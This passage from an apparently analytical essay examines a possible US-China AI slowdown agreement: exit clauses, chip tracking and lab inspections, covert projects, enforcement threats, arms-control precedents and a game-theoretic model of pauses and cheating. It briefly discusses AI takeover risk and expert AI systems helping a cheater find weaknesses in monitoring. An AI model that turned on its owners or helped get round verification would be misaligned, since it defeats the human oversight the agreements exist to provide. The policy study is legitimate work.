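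A member could also leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it. Finke includes this option mainly in case a country outside the agreement starts to catch up, and wouldn't recommend it if no such country existed. The notice period is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months. Members could then respond before an outsider overtook them.

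That reasoning assumes a country must build a data centre before it can race, but under Plan A the data centres would already be running. On Davidson's figures, a country that left in 2033 could complete an intelligence explosion about two weeks after its four-month notice period ended. The other members might well spend those four months preparing to start their own on the same day as the departing country.

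## Whether an agreement would be signed, verified and kept

Rules for ending an agreement matter only if the United States and China sign one and it lasts long enough for the rules to apply. Neither government is likely to sign unless it thinks it could catch the other cheating, and detecting a violation does little good if nobody responds to it.

### What each government would gain and lose

China's best reason to sign is that it is behind the United States in AI. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander argues that an enforced tie would favour the country that is losing the race, and that Chinese leaders share American worries about the speed of change. China would have less reason to sign if it expected to catch up soon. Some commentators on Plan A think China would accept equality with the United States in AI but would never sign a treaty that preserved American superiority.

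An agreement that left the United States and China tied in AI would require the United States to give up its lead. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Even Amodei, who would support a slowdown that both countries could enforce and verify, doubts they would agree to stop building more powerful models.

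Kokotajlo thinks Americans have more reason to want a deal on AI than they had to want nuclear arms control. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he points out that a country's nuclear weapons are very unlikely to harm the country itself, whereas he thinks AI systems built under current conditions would more likely than not turn on their owners. A president also couldn't use nuclear weapons to become a dictator, but a superintelligence would be as useful in domestic politics as in war. That last point may matter less to Chinese leaders, who might welcome a tool that secured their rule, though they would have to worry about which of them controlled it.

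Two governments that both want a deal can still fail to agree on terms. Suppose China will sign only if it gets at least half as much compute as the United States, and the United States will let China have at most a quarter as much. No division of compute satisfies both. Negotiators could offer something else in exchange, such as lower tariffs or a share of the profits from AI. Both governments might also accept worse terms if they became more afraid of an AI race.

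Gordon Goldstein, who writes on technology and security for the Council on Foreign Relations, argues in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (2026) that China has shown some interest in safeguards, but largely to blunt America's advantage. That motive would make China bargain hard over how much of the advantage survived, but it wouldn't ruin a deal that inspectors could check.

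Others expect events to change the American and Chinese governments' minds. On 28 July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies urged the American government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI research, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message. Choussat and Khoja (2026) report this in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* and argue that the worst dangers, such as a rogue AI or an AI-assisted terrorist attack, would threaten both countries, whichever had built the system. They think that if a crisis led the United States to slow down at home and offer mutual inspections, China would have a strong incentive to accept.

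Waiting for a crisis would make governments more likely to sign an agreement, but it would also make the agreement harder to enforce. In a discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, one of the plan's authors thought a deal would become more feasible as AI's effects grew but would work better if it started earlier.

### Why the size of the gap matters

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models the kind of bargain that rivals in a technology race could keep without anyone to enforce it. In the model, a leader and a laggard each build up knowledge over time. Discoveries arrive at random. Most bring benefits at once, but some cause accidents that harm both sides. Whoever first reaches "transformative AI" wins a large prize, and the other side suffers a loss.

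The leader can offer the laggard a pact in which the laggard gives up the race for the prize and the leader shares some of its other discoveries in return. If either side breaks the pact, the other can resume racing.

In this pact, the leader shares its technology and the laggard gives up the race. When the prize is very valuable, the pact works only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. A laggard that is close behind has a good chance of winning, so shared technology is unlikely to persuade it to give up. If the laggard is very far behind, the leader expects to win anyway and has little reason to share.

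Offering the laggard money to stop racing works less well than sharing knowledge with it. If the leader paid every year, the laggard would refuse, because it would foresee the leader pulling further ahead and ending the payments once the laggard could no longer catch up. If the leader paid everything at the start, the laggard could take the money and keep racing. Shared discoveries keep the laggard close enough to re-enter the race, so the leader has a continuing reason to keep its side of the agreement.

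The pact can work without perfect monitoring. Stafford and Trager note that a leader who hid a discovery would usually have to give up selling products based on it, because the laggard would notice them.

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a historical example of an international agreement to restrict a dangerous technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) helps members with civilian nuclear technology, and in return they promise not to build nuclear weapons. About 40 countries could build these weapons, but only nine have. Alliances also explain some of this restraint, since many of those countries rely on American protection.

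The model measures the lead as a gap in knowledge, not in months, so it can't show whether an American lead of four to eight months is too small, too large or about right. It does support Marsh's point that a wider lead could remove America's own reason to make a deal. But in the model's pact, unlike in Plan A, only the laggard gives up the race, and the leader may still build transformative AI. If China would reject any treaty that locked in American superiority, it would probably reject this pact too. The model better supports a narrower idea, that sharing technology can help secure restraint.

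### Talks in late 2026

During Xi's state visit to Washington in September, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), so the name doesn't mean that the talks are about AI far beyond human ability.

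On 10 November, before Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and China would use their dialogue to share methods for testing advanced models and to warn each other of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) makes clear that neither side has promised to slow down. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

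These steps resemble the early stages of MIRI's plan, in which governments set up secure channels before they negotiate limits. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that the United States also use the dialogue to prepare ways of verifying a future agreement. These preparations would not commit either country to slowing down, so even a president who wanted to stay ahead could accept them. They would also let the countries reach an agreement sooner if political support for one grew.

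Wider diplomacy has produced more declarations than limits on AI. At the end of a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. Participants also wanted shared regional pools of chips for poorer countries, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Many governments may ask for something similar in return for joining an agreement. The next day, he told the Security Council that countries needed common baselines for frontier AI and common methods to verify its risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

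In September, Guterres warned that isolated, unverifiable voluntary pauses would not solve the problem, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). A framework finished in late 2027 would be ready only a few months before OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher.

Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", the UK Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November. The compact would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Three weeks earlier, six countries, including France and Canada, had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines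 or common limits on risk, The Next Web reported in November. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

### Why AI is harder to check than missiles

In June 2026, Anthropic described the difficulties of verification in "When AI builds itself", a report on its progress towards self-improving AI. The company thought a slowdown would probably be good if the world could achieve one. That would require several well-funded developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, with each able to check that the others had stopped.

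Goldstein quotes Anthropic's comparison with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of missiles. Governments took decades to build the equipment and trust that such treaties need, and Anthropic doesn't expect to have that long. It adds that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos" and use general-purpose inputs, and that a developer who secretly continued while others paused could take the lead.

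Large data centres can be detected by satellite at least as easily as missile silos. It is harder to find out what the chips inside are doing because, unlike a missile, which has one purpose, the same chips can serve customers and train a forbidden model on the same day.

Small violations also matter more than they do in nuclear arms control. A country that hid ten missiles would barely change the balance between two arsenals of thousands, but a secret AI project might completely change the balance of power if it reached superintelligence first. Hidden chips, unlike hidden missiles, also become more useful over time, because each improvement in algorithms lets the same chips train a more capable model.

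### Following the chips

Verification would start with the chips. Alexander describes how Plan A would do this:

1. The United States and China tell chip designers and factories to sell only to licensed customers, and both send inspectors to check.
2. They trace existing chips through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. Most are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power station produces, so they are hard to miss.
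3. Owners move the chips to licensed data centres, or "whitesites", which auditors from both countries can enter.
4. Monitoring equipment at these sites shows both governments what the chips are doing, and auditors check that nobody has tampered with it.

The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could locate about 98.5% of existing chips this way. Kokotajlo says that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that countries could declare, and expects the monitoring to add only 0.1–1% to the cost of a new data centre.

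*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), an earlier MIRI study, also recommends tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres, and compares two ways of doing it. Inspectors could count the chips in each data centre and install cameras to check that they stay there. Governments could begin this at once. Alternatively, chips could be located by having them exchange signals with servers around the world, since replies take longer to travel a greater distance. This would be less intrusive, but the locations would be reliable only if the chips had much better protection against tampering.

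Governments would then have to check how owners used the chips. One method works like financial auditing. A data centre keeps a record of every job, inspectors repeat a sample of the jobs on computers that both sides trust, and the owner shows that the recorded jobs left too little chip time for a forbidden training run.

A lower ceiling on the size of training runs leaves a wider margin of safety but requires much more exact verification. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 H100s, which provide about 88 million chip-hours a year, and inspectors can account for 99% of those hours. The remaining 1% is about 880,000 chip-hours. By the figures in MIRI's draft treaty, a training run at the treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP needs about 280,000 chip-hours, so the unexplained time would be enough for three such runs. A run as large as the biggest of late 2025 would need about 140 million, more than the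 whole data centre provides in a year.

Scher and Thiergart also suggest making some chips unsuitable for training. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange huge amounts of data constantly, but answering a user's question requires only a little text to go in and out. Owners could divide their chips into groups of perhaps 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The groups could still serve customers but couldn't efficiently train a large model together. This needs only small changes to existing technology, plus inspectors to check the cables.

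Most of the other technical methods needed years of development when Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024. Alexander estimated in July 2026 that the monitoring equipment for Plan A would be ready in one to two years. Governments that signed an agreement in 2027 would probably have to rely at first on people instead of devices to verify it.

### Inspecting whole companies

Choussat and Khoja, who work at the Center for AI Safety, think human inspectors could verify an agreement without new technology. They argue that the supposed need for new technology comes from trying to keep secrets during verification. If governments were willing to reveal those secrets, American and Chinese inspectors could work inside each other's AI companies, which Choussat and Khoja call whole-lab inspection.

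Inspectors could walk around offices and data centres, question employees, and read the company's messages, code and records of computer use, but they couldn't change anything. Much of this information already exists, because AI companies keep logs of their experiments and most record employees' screens and keystrokes to produce training data and automate work. Inspectors could have AI systems search these records for anything that needed a closer look.

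Inspections would let governments enforce rules that go well beyond a limit on FLOP. Inspectors could check whether the jobs using the most compute involved AI systems doing capability research on their own. Governments could also limit how long AI agents work without supervision. If inspectors examined post-training data, governments could allow training in medicine or resistance to misuse while forbidding training that made a model more capable in general.

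Inspections would expose AI companies' secrets to rival countries. Choussat and Khoja argue that rivals can already steal most of what inspectors would see, because employees change jobs, companies discuss breakthroughs on internal chat systems, and spies can bribe staff or break into networks. If they are right, inspections would reveal little that the United States could otherwise have kept secret. But Chinese inspectors would still learn more than American ones, because American companies are ahead. Organised access to everything would also be more useful than scattered leaks.

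Whole-lab inspection also works only if inspectors know the lab exists. They could watch OpenAI or Alibaba closely and still miss a military project elsewhere, so chip tracking would remain essential. People who run a lab also have many opportunities to mislead inspectors, especially if their government helps them. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower protections to be effective, since a large secret project needs many people to keep quiet. Whistleblowers would probably be rarer in China, where the personal risk is greater.

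### What a covert project could achieve

Some chips would escape any count. The AI Futures Project describes a case in which China hides about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or about 0.25% of the roughly 200 million in the world at the start of 2029. The team's best guess is that such a project has about a 10% chance of reaching top-expert-level AI undetected before 2040.

The team estimates that a covert project would take more than a decade to reach superintelligence, though a leading company would have been only about a year away without the deal. The team's reason is that progress depends heavily on compute, and the covert project would have about a thirtieth as much as a leading company had before the deal. By the team's estimate of how compute affects speed, which Davidson also uses, this would make the work about eleven times slower, so one year would become eleven.

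The result depends heavily on how many chips China could hide. According to a commenter on *Additional research for Plan A*, who quotes the plan's supplement on covert projects, the supplement estimates that a Chinese effort beginning a year before the deal could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. With 200 million H100-equivalents in the world, that is 200,000 to 2.8 million. The commenter gives a median of 1.5 million, and a member of the team replied that this figure does not account for later detection. If China hid three times as many chips as in the team's case, the eleven years would shrink to about five.

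Better algorithms would shorten the time further, which is partly why Plan A holds them back. The team thinks a sudden discovery that removes the need for large amounts of compute is unlikely, because such discoveries have been rare. The 10% is a rough judgement, since the team's members had different intuitions about covert projects while writing and are still very uncertain.

The same team estimates about a 50% chance that the agreement dissolves or seriously weakens before 2040, five times its estimate for a successful covert project. On these estimates, an open breakdown is the greater danger, which favours plans that leave little spare compute for a race, such as Davidson's, over plans designed mainly to keep covert projects weak.

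### Threatening to destroy data centres

To prevent a breakdown, Plan A relies on each country's ability to destroy the other's data centres. Kokotajlo explains that the aim is to return both sides roughly to where they were before the deal, so that neither can race with the chips built since. In his Forethought essay, Davidson doubts that governments could detect a violation in time or act fast enough, or that they would choose to act at all.

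A government would have little time to respond to cheating. Davidson expects an intelligence explosion to take two weeks by 2033, so if inspectors needed three days to confirm a violation, their government would have eleven days left to act. In 2040, on his figures, the explosion would take less than a day and would be over before the inspectors finished. A cheater might also copy its new models elsewhere before anyone destroyed the data centres, which would give it a lead in the next race.

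Faster detection brings the risk of false alarms. If a monitoring system wrongly reported a violation on one day in a thousand, it would raise three or four false alarms in ten years. Before destroying anything, governments would want people to check each report, but checking takes time. Davidson also worries that expert-level AI systems could help a cheater find weaknesses in the monitoring, and proposes that developers everywhere train their models to refuse such work.

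Even a government that was sure of a violation might not be able to act quickly, because the cheater could prepare to defend its data centres before it began cheating. Davidson suggests forbidding each country to keep military forces anywhere near its own data centres, including in the country that hosts them. Such a ban should be easier to check than how chips are used, because troops and air defences are visible, but it would also leave the data centres exposed to other attackers.

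Davidson's greatest doubt is whether a government would be willing to carry out the threat. Doing so would certainly and immediately damage its own economy, whereas the danger from a misaligned superintelligence is uncertain. The government would have to believe firmly in that danger, and presidents and public opinion change. Davidson points out that Nvidia successfully lobbied the American government to loosen controls on chip exports when far less was at stake. A government that spent a few days debating might lose its chance to act.

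The threat of a smaller penalty would be more credible. Either side could withhold the coded messages that keep the other's chips running, then resume them if inspectors found the alarm was false. This would do much less damage than bombing data centres and factories, and would provide the step that 1a3orn found missing between an angry phone call and destruction. The larger threat would still be necessary, because a country that had prepared to cheat might also have prepared for the messages to stop.

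### How arms control agreements ended

Choussat and Khoja take encouragement from the end of the Cold War. American and Russian inspectors visited each other's military bases for more than two decades and counted warheads, even while the Soviet Union was collapsing. But the best-known agreements of this kind have since ended:

| Agreement | Period | How countries checked it | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
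| INF Treaty | 1988–2019 | Inspections on site until 2001, then national intelligence | The US accused Russia of deploying a forbidden missile and withdrew |
| New START | 2011–2026 | Up to 18 inspections a year and regular exchanges of data | Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired |
| Iran nuclear deal | American participation 2016–2018 | IAEA inspections and monitoring of nuclear sites | The US withdrew, although inspectors reported that Iran was complying |

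The INF Treaty, New START and the Iran nuclear deal all broke down for reasons other than poor verification. American intelligence found what the government considered a Russian violation of the INF Treaty. The United States accused Russia publicly in 2014, Russia denied it, and they argued for five years before the United States left. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined the treaty, was free to build the missiles it banned. New START broke down over the war in Ukraine, and the Iran deal broke down because a new American president thought its terms were bad.

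The INF case supports Davidson's doubt about whether governments would be willing to punish a violation. The United States had evidence that convinced it of a violation, and it responded by arguing, imposing sanctions and eventually withdrawing from the treaty. It could take five years to do this because a few extra missiles in Europe did not immediately threaten its survival. Governments that caught a rival starting an intelligence explosion might have days to respond. Fear could make them act faster than the United States did over missiles, but no arms control treaty has tested whether a government would destroy much of its own economy to punish a violation.

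The Iran case shows that an election can endanger an agreement. Plan A begins in 2029 and would have to survive the American presidential elections of 2032 and 2036. A president who thought the danger exaggerated could withdraw from a working agreement, and a long period without disasters might strengthen that opinion. The benefits of AI could help sustain the agreement, as civilian nuclear technology did for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because voters who received a large yearly dividend from a regulated AI industry would have a reason to keep it.

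Kokotajlo expects cooperation on AI to look more like the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union during the Second World War than like a treaty that two governments sign and then carry out separately. Hundreds of officials would be in constant contact, settling problems as they arose. The two countries coordinated their campaigns against Germany even though they had been hostile before the war and Soviet spies were stealing secrets from the Manhattan Project throughout it. Constant contact might settle disputes like the one over the Chinese learning method in 2031 more quickly than a formal procedure would.

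The alliance also fell apart within a few years of Germany's defeat, once the shared enemy was gone. An agreement on AI has a similar weakness, since it would depend on both governments continuing to fear a danger that the agreement prevented them from seeing. If the AI Futures Project's estimate of a 50% chance of failure by 2040 is right, an agreement that began in 2029 would have about a 6% chance of failing each year. At that rate, its chance of lasting fifteen years would be about 39%, and its chance of lasting forty would be about 8%.

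## A worked model of racing, pausing alone and pausing together

An agreement to pause can weaken even while both sides keep it. Chips pile up during the pause, so a country that cheats in the second year can catch up faster than one that cheats in the first month. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses a model to work out how much this matters. The model also covers an open race and a pause by one country alone.

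Gan chose the inputs for illustration, so the results aren't forecasts. Many of the inputs come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 post that gave them "for the sake of example". In that example, a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in AI takeover, and strict regulation could reduce the risk to about 40%. The post puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped. Gan used a six-month lead and added other assumptions, such as how much each government values survival and power.

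### Capability, safety knowledge and copying

The takeoff in the model begins when AI can do the engineering work of AI research. It ends when AI surpasses top human experts in every field, which is short of superintelligence. In between, an index of capability, *F*, rises from 0 to 1 at this speed:

speed = φ(*F*) × √(*xK*)

*K* is the country's compute, which doubles every six months, and *x* is the share it uses for capability research. Because of the square root, four times as much compute makes research only twice as fast. φ(*F*) is how much AI helps with the research, and it grows tenfold during the takeoff. At full speed, a country uses half its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research, and the rest to serve customers. It takes about 15 months to get halfway and only three more to finish.

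Better AI is more dangerous, but safety knowledge, *s*, reduces the danger:

monthly danger = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × speed] × e⁻ˢ

The first term, *h*, is the danger of having AI of a given capability in use for a month. The second is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. A year of safety research at the usual 5% adds about 1.03 to *s*, which cuts the danger at every later level to about 36% of what it would have been. Over a full-speed takeoff, the monthly dangers add up to 1.39, so the chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^−1.39, or 25%. Three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months, during the second half of the capability index.

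The other country, the follower, starts six months behind. Each month, its own research advances it by *a*, and copying closes a fraction δ of the gap *G* between the two countries. Its speed is therefore *a* + δ*G*. Copying here includes any transfer of knowledge from the leader.

### Why a six-month lead gives a year of room

Suppose the leader stops and the follower's own research continues at a constant speed. The gap shrinks at the speed *a* + δ*G*, which is the same as δ × (*G* + *a*/δ). The quantity *G* + *a*/δ therefore shrinks continuously at the rate δ. It starts at *G*₀ + *a*/δ, where *G*₀ is the gap when the leader stops, and it equals *a*/δ when the gap reaches zero. In between, it has to shrink by a factor of 1 + δ*G*₀/*a*. If *u* stands for δ*G*₀/*a*, the ratio of copying to own research at the start, the catch-up time is:

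*T* = ln(1 + *u*)/δ

Before the leader stopped, the follower matched the leader's speed of *a* + δ*G*₀, so the lead in months was *G*₀/(*a* + δ*G*₀). Dividing the catch-up time by the lead gives (1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*)/*u*. When *u* is 3.9, this ratio is 2, so a leader six months ahead can stop for twelve months before the follower catches up.

This happens because the follower has less to copy as it gets closer. With *u* at 3.9, copying supplies 80% of its speed at first. It closes about 69% of the gap in the first six months, then takes another six months to close the rest, mostly through its own research. A follower that copied nothing would catch up in six months.

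The twelve-month catch-up time is an assumption, so the formula doesn't confirm it. If it is right, copying must supply 94% of the follower's progress when the lead is four months, 80% when it is six and 58% when it is eight. Nobody has measured this share for China, though it is roughly what tilmanr and Schaeffer thought people should ask about instead of the size of the lead.

The full model lets the follower's own research speed up as its compute grows. The follower still catches up in twelve months, and copying accounts for 81% of its initial progress. The catch-up time rises to 14.9 months if the rate of copying is halved, and to 13.5 months if the follower's own research is slowed by a quarter. Better security or chip controls could therefore give a leader a few extra months for a pause.

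### The three strategies compared

Gan calculates the chance of catastrophe anywhere in the world under two assumptions about how the danger ends. The first is that the danger ends everywhere when one country finishes its takeoff, and the second is that both projects run to completion.

| Strategy | First arrival ends the danger | Both projects run to completion |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
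| Leader alone pauses for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 12 months | 27% | Not reported |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

In the middle column, pausing alone for a year is almost as good as pausing together. During a pause, the leader moves its research compute to safety work, so safety work gets 55% of its chips. A year of this reduces the danger at every later level by nearly 90% under the model's formula, whether or not the follower pauses too.

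Pausing together helps mainly because the pause can last longer. A leader that pauses alone for more than twelve months loses its lead, but two countries that pause together can continue for 24 or 36 months. A 36-month pause lowers the risk to 2.3%.

But most of this safety depends on what happens after the pause. If the follower's project runs to completion, the risk after a 24-month joint pause is 79% instead of 7%. The follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader, and it still has to get through the most dangerous stretch. The 7% figure therefore holds only if the leader can make the follower's project safe or stop it, which is close to having a decisive strategic advantage.

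Sharing safety research would also reduce the follower's danger. Gan tests this for the leader's twelve-month pause, with both projects running to completion. The risk falls from 94% to 62% if the follower learns about safety as fast as the leader. It falls to 47% if the follower still learns more slowly but adopts half of the leader's safety progress.

The model also assigns unusually little danger to speed. After a 24-month pause, both countries have 16 times as much compute and return to full speed, so the leader's takeoff takes about six and a half months instead of 18. Supporters of a slow takeoff would expect this to be very dangerous. In the model, though, training a stronger system adds the same danger at any speed, and a faster takeoff means fewer months with each dangerous system. Speed does harm only by leaving less time for safety research, and the pause has already provided that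 time. If people need to study advanced systems to learn how to control them, 7% is too low even when the first arrival ends the danger.

### Safety rules that backfire in a race

A government might prefer to slow its companies without stopping them. The AI Futures Project suggests several ways to do this, including a limit on each company's monthly risk and a rule that companies may use only models at least nine months old for AI research. Gan tests versions of these rules, assuming that the follower keeps racing and, again, that the first arrival ends the danger. Because of rounding, the last two columns don't always add up to the total.

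| Leader's policy | Total risk | From the leader's AI | From the follower's AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 67% | 13% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 49% | 47% |
| Only older models for AI research | 87% | 51% | 36% |
| 12-month pause, all compute for customers | 71% | 53% | 18% |
| Full speed, 25% of compute for safety | 57% | 41% | 16% |
| 5% of compute for capability research, 25% for safety | 41% | 11% | 31% |
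| 12-month pause, freed compute for safety | 29% | 19% | 10% |

Leaving aside the follower, the risk ceiling lowers the danger from the leader's AI from 75% to 65%, and the rule about older models lowers it to 68%. But both raise the risk to the world because they slow the leader late in the takeoff, when AI is most dangerous. The follower then catches up, and two highly dangerous projects run at the same time for months before either finishes.

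The AI Futures Project would still rather slow down late, as in Plan A, but it assumes that the United States would speed up again if China were about to overtake it. The leader in Gan's test keeps to its rule instead, which makes the result worse. Still, a late slowdown needs either a way to speed up again in time or an agreement that slows the follower too.

The two twelve-month pauses differ only in how the leader uses the freed compute. The risk is 71% if it all goes to customers and 29% if it goes to safety research. Most of the benefit of a pause in this model therefore comes from the safety research.

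Companies within one country face a similar problem. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies. When they race, they finish the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75% risk. A shared limit on their research, set for their joint benefit, would lengthen the takeoff to 69 months and cut the risk to 4.1%. In September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers safety controls and audits. The accord doesn't limit speed, so in the model it doesn't slow the race.

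But no country could safely take 69 months while a foreign rival was racing. In the two-country model, the rival would take the lead after about 13.6 months under a common rule that ignored it.

### Whether either country would cheat

A long joint pause helps only if both governments keep to it. Gan gives each of them a score for four possible outcomes:

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
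| Leader pauses | Both get 2.5 | Leader gets 0.6, follower 3.2 |
| Leader advances | Leader gets 3.2, follower 0.6 | Both get 1.0 |

The scores come from a few assumptions. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and strategic control is worth another 4, which they share equally unless one of them advances alone and takes it all. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's score, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

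- **Pausing together:** 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
- **Advancing while the other pauses:** 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
- **Racing:** 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
- **Pausing while the other advances:** 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma, and both countries would advance.

Monitoring can deter cheating. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if inspectors don't discover its secret programme in time. If they do, the other country restarts its own programme and both get 1.0. The threat to restart is believable because the other country would get only 0.6 by waiting. Once the chance of timely detection reaches about 32%, cheating is worth no more on average than the 2.5 from complying.

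That is enough to deter a government that thinks in these terms, but one that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. Reducing its chance of success to 10% would take six times as much monitoring.

The two governments wouldn't pay for that much monitoring. Each gains 1.5 by pausing together instead of racing, so each will spend at most 1.5 on monitoring. At the price Gan assumes, this would pay for inspectors who take 18 months on average to discover a secret programme. They would have a 32% chance of finding it within 6.89 months.

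Even with enough monitoring, a government that expected the other to cheat would do better to advance too. The model therefore shows when an agreement could work, but not that governments would reach one.

### Why time runs out

The response window is the time a country has to discover cheating and react before it loses its position. If the follower cheats, the window is the time it needs to catch up minus the time the leader takes to restart. The window starts at twelve months and shrinks because the follower's compute keeps growing even if neither country improves its AI. In the table, the leader can restart at once, and the chance of detection is for the most monitoring the two countries would pay for.

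| Month of the pause | Response window | Chance of detection in time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 49% |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 43% |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 38% |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 33% |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 27% |

The window falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, the monitoring needed to deter the follower costs more than a joint pause is worth to either country, so neither would still keep the agreement voluntarily. The capability gap is the same then as on the first day, but the follower's compute has grown about ninefold.

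This date depends heavily on the price of monitoring. At half the price, the planned 36-month pause in Gan's example lasts until month 31.8, when too little of the pause remains for a cheater to catch up. At double the price, the agreement can't begin. The date also depends on how quickly the leader can restart. The agreement lasts only until month 14.8 if restarting takes one month, and until month 10.9 if it takes two.

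Shared safety research makes the agreement more valuable, which helps it last longer. If the follower matches the leader's safety research for as long as both comply, the model's risk after a 36-month joint pause falls by 32%. Applying the same reduction to the game lowers the risk of a joint pause from 10% to 6.8% and raises its value from 2.5 to 2.6. Both countries then have less reason to cheat and will pay more for monitoring, so the agreement lasts until month 25.5. The change is worthwhile unless the extra inspections raise the cost of monitoring by more than 27%.

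The smaller the gap between countries, the less time they have. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months using only its own research. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and the agreement couldn't begin at the assumed price of monitoring, though it could at half that price.

When countries are equally capable, one that cheats has no gap to close and takes the lead immediately. An agreement between them can work only if a cheater needs a substantial lead before it can dominate. If that lead equals the progress made in the first twelve months of a full-speed takeoff, the agreement lasts until month 12.4, but if six months' progress is enough, the agreement can't begin.

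A wide lead therefore makes an agreement easier to enforce, which supports part of Anthropic's case for one. But the lead can also make the follower less willing to comply. If the leader would get 55% of strategic control in a race instead of 50%, the follower gains less from a joint pause, and the agreement lasts only until month 10.8. At 60%, it lasts until month 2.9. Gan varies the lead and the shares of control separately, so the model can't show which size of lead would be best.

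### Plan A's five-year pause

Plan A would pause AI development for 60 months, more than three times as long as the agreement lasts in the main example. That comparison understates how long an agreement could last under Plan A, because the window closes as compute grows, and compute would grow more slowly under the plan. The plan's supplement, which Forethought quotes, implies that compute would double every 12 to 36 months in those years instead of every six. The ninefold growth that ends the agreement in the example would take a little over three years at the fastest of these rates and about nine and a half at the slowest. At the middle of the range, it would take just under five years, about the length of the pause.

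Other parts of Plan A would shorten the time a cheater needs. Its open research and division of compute would make the two countries nearly equal by the time of the pause. The plan also pauses at about the level where the model's takeoff ends, while Gan studies a pause at the start of takeoff. AI at that level would make research much faster, and the compute overhang would speed it up further, so a cheater might need far less time than in the example.

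Plan A also includes a punishment for cheating that is harsher than a new race. Suppose the other country destroyed the cheater's data centres, leaving the cheater with 0 instead of 1.0. A 22% chance of detection would then deter cheating, and the agreement in the example would last until about month 30. But if the other country expected to lose its own data centres in return, striking might leave it with less than the 0.6 it would get by waiting. It would then choose to wait, which is Davidson's main worry about the threat.

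Governments could also tighten the limits as the time needed to reach dangerous AI shrank. *AI breakout time* (2026), a forum post, proposes a ceiling low enough that a skilled, well-funded team would need two to three years to get from permitted AI to dangerous AI. Such estimates are unreliable, so the long target is meant to leave at least one year in practice. If a better algorithm leaked, governments would lower the ceiling, delete the strongest permitted models or reduce the number of chips anyone could hold. The Iran nuclear deal similarly aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb.

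In Gan's model, the window would not shrink if the number of chips stayed constant and algorithms didn't improve. Creating a window of two or three years now would be much harder. *AI breakout time* says AI could be fully improving itself within one to two years at the present rate, and proposes deleting GPT-6 and some of Anthropic's strongest models to gain time.

### How much depends on the assumptions

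The agreement game assumes a smaller gap between the risks of pausing and racing than the rest of the model does. It uses 10% for a joint pause and 40% for a race to reflect how governments might see the danger, while the rest of the model gives 2.3% for a 36-month joint pause and 80% for a race. With the latter figures, a race is at first so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower cheat than restart. The leader's threat to restart becomes believable only after 6.1 months, when safety research has made a race less deadly, and the agreement can then work until month 10.4.

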